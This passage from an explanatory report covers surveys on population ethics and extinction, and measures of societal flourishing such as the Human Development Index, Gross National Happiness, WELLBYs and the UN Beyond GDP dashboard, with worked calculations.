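The economist David Reinstein summarized two expert reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make the world negative overall. If people again answered 62%, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally and just wanting a clear majority before calling a world good or bad. The other reviewer, who is anonymous, objected that an average of different moral positions may be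 a position nobody holds. Answers of 51% and 73% average 62%, but the people who gave them disagree about whether the 60/40 civilization should exist.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues for preventing the worst futures first, based on the finding that people give more weight to suffering than to happiness. But when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world, participants thought the happy person improved it about as much as the unhappy one made it worse.

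### What a promised utopia changes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Derek Parfit, who devised the original comparison, thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. Many academics who work on reducing the risk of extinction agree, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Different groups of participants saw different versions of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third group was reminded of the long-term consequences, and a fourth was told that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime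 or sadness.

The table gives the share who thought the final step was worse, among those who ranked the three outcomes as expected.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

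Most people therefore seem to care a great deal about a good future once someone describes it. In the utopia version, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so happiness may not explain the whole increase. Many people may also not expect anything like this utopia. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant thought the future would be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

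These answers can't show whether people are fussy. Suppose every death counts equally and *F* is the value of the lost future, measured in percentage points of the world's population. The step from none to 80% costs 80, and the step from 80% to 100% costs 20 + *F*. The final step is worse if

$$20 + F > 80$$

so a participant only has to think that the future is worth more than the deaths of 60% of humanity, about five billion people. Someone who thinks it is worth six billion lives gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is worth trillions of times more.

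People also don't seem to consider the value of the future when they set priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China. About 69% of the American and 70% of the Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's top priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%, but the differences between the countries weren't statistically significant.

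About 63% of the Americans nevertheless agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority". When a different American sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, the researchers first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Asking this first roughly halved the risk of extinction at which people said preventing extinction should be the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change how they ranked extinction against other problems.

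### What imagining a better society does

In *Collective futures* (2013), Bain, Hornsey and colleagues studied which imagined futures affect what people want to do now. In eight studies, 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or success in limiting climate change. They rated how crime, inequality, technology, people's character and people's values would differ from today. Support for a change was most consistently linked to the belief that it would make people warmer and more moral. The description of common-sense utopia is mostly about happiness, freedom and abundance, so it may leave out what motivates people most.

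In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Fernando, Burden and colleagues tested whether thinking about an ideal society makes people act or merely gives them an escape. Participants who had imagined their own utopia were more willing to criticize their society and try to change it. Fernando and colleagues also found evidence that this works through *mental contrasting*, imagining the ideal first and then comparing the present with it. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* suggests that dystopias can have a similar effect, by showing people what to avoid.

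These are effects on what people say they intend to do, and they may not last. They also don't show whether an ideal is good, because a bad ideal can motivate people too, as it did those who took over Münster in 1534.

### Enough, or as much as possible

Many participants in these studies seem to want enough rather than the most, but we can't tell how strongly this counts as evidence about what is valuable. Their modest hopes for their own lives may be sensible, but their modest wishes about lifespan look more like a limit of imagination, since they stay so close to the lifespans people know. Answers about population size, like answers about the experience machine, depend heavily on wording and on whether people stop to think. Even after reflection, participants' answers stayed well short of the total view when the larger population was much less happy. People who reject the total view can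 take some encouragement from that, though people who accept it can reply that nobody can picture a billion lives.

The results also depend on who answers. Most of the experiments on extinction and population used people who take online surveys for small payments, nearly all of them in the US or UK. The people devoted to reducing existential risk came from a newsletter and social media groups, and the 86% in their column shows how far a selected group can differ from the public. Surveys about AI can have the same problem. A company that interviews its own users hears from people who already think its product is worth using, so even a huge number of interviews wouldn't show what everyone else wants.

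None of these studies described a future transformed by AI. None asked whether people would accept digital beings as successors, prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of something vastly better, or mind if others used distant galaxies for purposes they didn't share.

The most useful survey question may be how much people care about what happens in distant galaxies. If most people care little about that and want a long, happy life among people they love, a minority with more exacting goals could trade with them and get most of what it wants. But someone who now wants to live to 120 may want longer at 119, so a deal based on today's answers should let people change their minds.

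## Measuring whether a civilization is flourishing

Governments have long relied on economic statistics to judge how well people are living, since surveys of people's ideals don't show this. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that such figures were a poor guide to a nation's welfare, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Anyone who builds a better measure has to decide what makes lives go well and how much each part matters, so the result depends on a theory of value, even if the designers don't state one.

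### Life, school and income

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP places each quantity on a scale between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

$$I = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The table shows this calculation for Benin in 2023, with figures from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). The calculation uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one.

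| | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Schooling adults have had (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The two schooling figures average 0.396, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

$$\text{HDI} = (0.628 \times 0.396 \times 0.550)^{1/3} = 0.515$$

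Countries that score below 0.550 on the Human Development Index count as having low human development. The index can rank countries very differently than income does. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), income per person is $75,827 in Brunei and $20,753 in Georgia, yet Georgia scores 0.844 and Brunei 0.837, mainly because Georgians spend longer in school.

The HDI formula also implies a trade-off between income and life expectancy. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as about $355 more income per person, and in Georgia as much as about $2,100. In Brunei, no amount of extra income could match it, because income there is already above the maximum the index counts. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) describes equal weights like the HDI's as transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

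National averages also hide inequality, so UNDP publishes an inequality-adjusted version of the Human Development Index. If two people earn 1 and 4, their average is 2.5 but their geometric mean is 2, so UNDP would cut the income index by the 20% difference. After similar cuts for health and education, Nepal's score falls from 0.622 to 0.437.

The HDI would not work in a radically different world. Suppose the people of common-sense utopia learned everything from AI tutors and nobody went to school. Their education index would be 0, and since the HDI multiplies its parts, so would their whole score, far below Benin's. UNDP would presumably change the formula first, but it would then have to decide whether the index had included schooling for its own sake or only as a sign of knowledge. The index also caps life expectancy at 85 years, which Hong Kong has already passed, so a country where people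 lived to 300 would get no credit for the years beyond 85.

### Enough of everything in Bhutan

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index covers nine equally weighted domains, including health, time use, culture, community and the environment, through 33 indicators. Each indicator has a sufficiency cut-off. For sleep it is eight hours a night, and anything beyond that adds nothing. A person counts as happy if she has enough in about two thirds of the weighted indicators, and

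$$\text{GNH} = 1 - (\text{share not yet happy}) \times (\text{average share of indicators in which they lack enough})$$

In 2010, 59.1% of Bhutanese were not yet happy, and on average they fell short in 43.4% of the indicators. The index score was therefore 1 − 0.591 × 0.434, or about 0.743. In the 2022 survey it was 0.781.

The cut-offs suit people who want enough rather than the most, as many do in surveys of ideal lives. They would be a poor guide for anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to the amount of good, because once everyone had enough, the index would stay at 1 however much better or larger the society became. The designers also had to decide what people need enough of. One cultural indicator concerns Bhutan's traditional code of conduct, which the government made compulsory in 1989. Over the next few years, about 100,000 Nepali speakers left the country, many of them forced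 out, and a survey of residents can't include them.

### Answers from 0 to 10

A simpler method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. A *wellbeing-year*, or WELLBY, is one point on that scale for one person for one year. If a programme raises a thousand people from 6 to 6.5 for two years, it produces 1,000 WELLBYs. In its 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury valued each WELLBY at about £13,000, so the programme would be worth about £13 million.

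Saving lives is harder to value this way, because someone has to decide which score is neutral, meaning as good as not being alive. With the same survey data, saving a woman who would live another 40 years at 5 out of 10 adds 200 WELLBYs if the neutral score is 0, 120 if it is 2, and none if it is 5.

The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard and Byron Johnson at Baylor University, is meant to survey the same people every year for five years. The first results, published in 2025, came from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. The questions cover happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial stability. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. Some rich countries did well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships. Average flourishing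 was about the same from ages 18 to 49 and then rose with age. That could mean that people flourish more as they get older or that recent generations are doing worse, and a single round of answers can't show which.

The gap between Indonesia's and Japan's scores may partly reflect how people answer, since Hornsey and colleagues found that people in holistic cultures such as Japan's had lower personal ideals, but people in Indonesia did not. A Japanese respondent who answers 6 may be as close to the life she wants as an Indonesian who answers 8.

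The relationship questions ask whether people are content with their friendships and find them as satisfying as they want. Descendants who feel no need for friends could truthfully answer 10 to both. An Aristotelian would need a different question, such as how many friends people have.

Answers can also stay the same while lives improve. Suppose someone's life is worth 70 units and the best life she can imagine is worth 100, so she rates hers 7 out of 10. Her granddaughter's life is worth 140, but she can imagine one worth 200, so she also answers 7. A similar effect might explain why Americans became much richer after the 1950s without reporting that they were much happier. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that Americans' wellbeing did rise substantially, once we allow for people reinterpreting the scale. They rely partly on people's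 memories of how satisfied they used to be, but people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

Researchers could check whether generations use a rating scale the same way by asking each to rate the same described life. If a grandmother rates it 6 and her granddaughter rates it 3, a 6 from the granddaughter indicates a better life than a 6 from the grandmother. This works less well over centuries, because a description that was ordinary in 1950 may be hard for people in 2500 to understand.

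### The United Nations looks beyond GDP

In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include life satisfaction, loneliness, healthy life expectancy, homicides, unpaid care work and the wealth share of the richest 1%. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for which many countries already collect data. Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 by July, according to the United Nations (2026).

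The experts couldn't agree on a headline number. One option they considered starts with household income, adjusts it for inequality, and reduces it if a country falls short on health or the environment, using weights based on people's preferences. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, had already proposed a single headline measure for the UN Economist Network. Governments are also divided over whether to have one headline number, a few or none. Talks resumed in November, and the United Nations expects them to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

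A dashboard avoids weighting its indicators against each other, but its designers still choose which ones to include. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP holds that the planet has value of its own, so its dashboard includes an index of how intact ecosystems are. A strict welfarist would count ecosystems only if they affected someone's wellbeing. None of the group's indicators estimates the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so a world with a 10% chance of nuclear war next year could have the same readings as a safe one.

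The newest UN figures show how much the choice of measure matters. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global Human Development Index (HDI) rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the 2025 pace, the world will reach "very high" human development around 2060 instead of 2030. On the report's new index of people's relationship with nature, countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same, averaging 0.62 and 0.61.

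### Whether more people means more welfare

The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow found a less arbitrary way to combine goods in *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2016). They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, not knowing how rich she will be or how long she will live. They ask what share of American consumption would make a random life in the United States just as good. France's GDP per person was about 67% of the American level, but its welfare was about 92%, because the French lived longer, worked less and shared consumption more equally. The weight on longevity comes largely from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

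This is a measure of welfare per person, so a country of ten million can score the same as a country of a billion. Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow count the people as well in *Population and Welfare*. If *g<sub>c</sub>* is the growth of consumption per person and *g<sub>N</sub>* is the growth of population, welfare grows at

$$g_W = g_c + v\,g_N \qquad\qquad v = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}$$

Here *u*(*c*) is the value of a year lived at consumption *c*, and *v* is the same value measured in years of consumption. They find that *v* has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960, so a 1% increase in population adds about as much to total welfare as a 3% increase in consumption per person.

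This reverses the ranking of Japan and Mexico. Since 1960, consumption per person has grown by about 3% a year in Japan and 2% in Mexico, while population has grown by about 0.5% a year in Japan and 2% in Mexico. With *v* at 3 for both countries, welfare grew by about 4.5% a year in Japan and 8% in Mexico. Mexico stays ahead as long as *v* is above two thirds.

This is the total view applied to national accounts. Someone who cares only about the average sets *v* to 0 and puts Japan first. On a critical-level view *v* is smaller, and a high enough critical level would also put Japan first. More accurate statistics wouldn't settle the disagreement.

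### Scores that rise while lives get worse

When people benefit from a high score, they have a reason to raise it without improving what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In 2021, the World Bank stopped ranking countries by how easy it was to do business there, after outside investigators concluded that staff had altered figures in ways that improved China's position. A government that made life satisfaction its target could pressure people to give higher answers in surveys. Several measures from independent bodies would be harder to fake, because officials would have to distort all of them.

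Changing what people feel could raise a satisfaction score more effectively than faking the figures. A future government or company might even design minds that are satisfied from the start. Suppose eight billion people report an average life satisfaction of 6 out of 10, and a company creates 72 billion digital minds that always answer 10. Even if every human's satisfaction then fell by two points, the average across humans and digital minds would rise to 9.4.

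We would also need to know whether those minds felt anything. Researchers can at least study animals' behaviour and nervous systems. In one experiment, lame chickens ate more of the feed that contained a painkiller than healthy chickens did. An AI system trained on human writing might describe feelings because people do, and its developer could train it to deny having any.

Even for animals, uncertainty about their capacity for welfare is large enough to change whether total welfare is positive or negative. Suppose 8 billion people and 30 billion farmed animals are alive at any time, and each animal is as far below neutral, relative to its capacity for welfare, as the average person is above it. If an animal's capacity is a tenth of a person's, the people's wellbeing outweighs the animals' suffering by 8 to 3. If it is three tenths, the animals' suffering is greater, by 9 to 8. No existing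 index of national wellbeing includes this calculation.

### Signs that a society can keep improving

Nobody knows which theory of value is right, so it may be more useful to check whether a society could still discover and fix its mistakes. MacAskill's provisional conditions for a viatopia are a starting point, but he doesn't give a way to measure them. The table below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it. Its wealth indicator also appears on the UN dashboard.

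| Condition | Observable sign | Existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Low catastrophic risk | Few nuclear warheads on high alert | Federation of American Scientists' estimates |
| Low catastrophic risk | Companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences | None |
| Open options | Few constitutional clauses that nobody may amend | Comparative Constitutions Project |
| Open options | Claims to resources in space expire unless renewed | None |
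| Error correction | Scholars and journalists can criticize the powerful safely | Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) |
| Dispersed power | The richest 1% own a small share of wealth | World Inequality Database |
| Protection of those who cannot speak for themselves | Laws against cruelty cover farmed animals | World Animal Protection's Animal Protection Index |
| Protection of those who cannot speak for themselves | Developers must look for signs of suffering in digital minds before copying them | None |

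Some of these signs can mislead. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, so it would score worse on keeping options open than a constitution that a dictator could rewrite. A few warheads held by hostile governments in a crisis may also be more dangerous than many held by governments that trust each other. Adding the rows into one score would hide these cases. It would also require weighting, for example, nuclear risk against concentrated wealth, and those weights would be as hard to justify as the monetary value the HDI implies for a year of life.

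Historians could test whether freedom to criticize is a sign that a society corrects its mistakes. They could take harms that people eventually recognized, such as lead in petrol, and check whether countries with a freer press and freer universities in V-Dem's data acted sooner after the evidence became strong. If they did, the sign would be useful for mistakes of that kind. The test would reveal less about harms to animals or digital minds, because the victims can't complain publicly and many people still don't regard those harms as mistakes.
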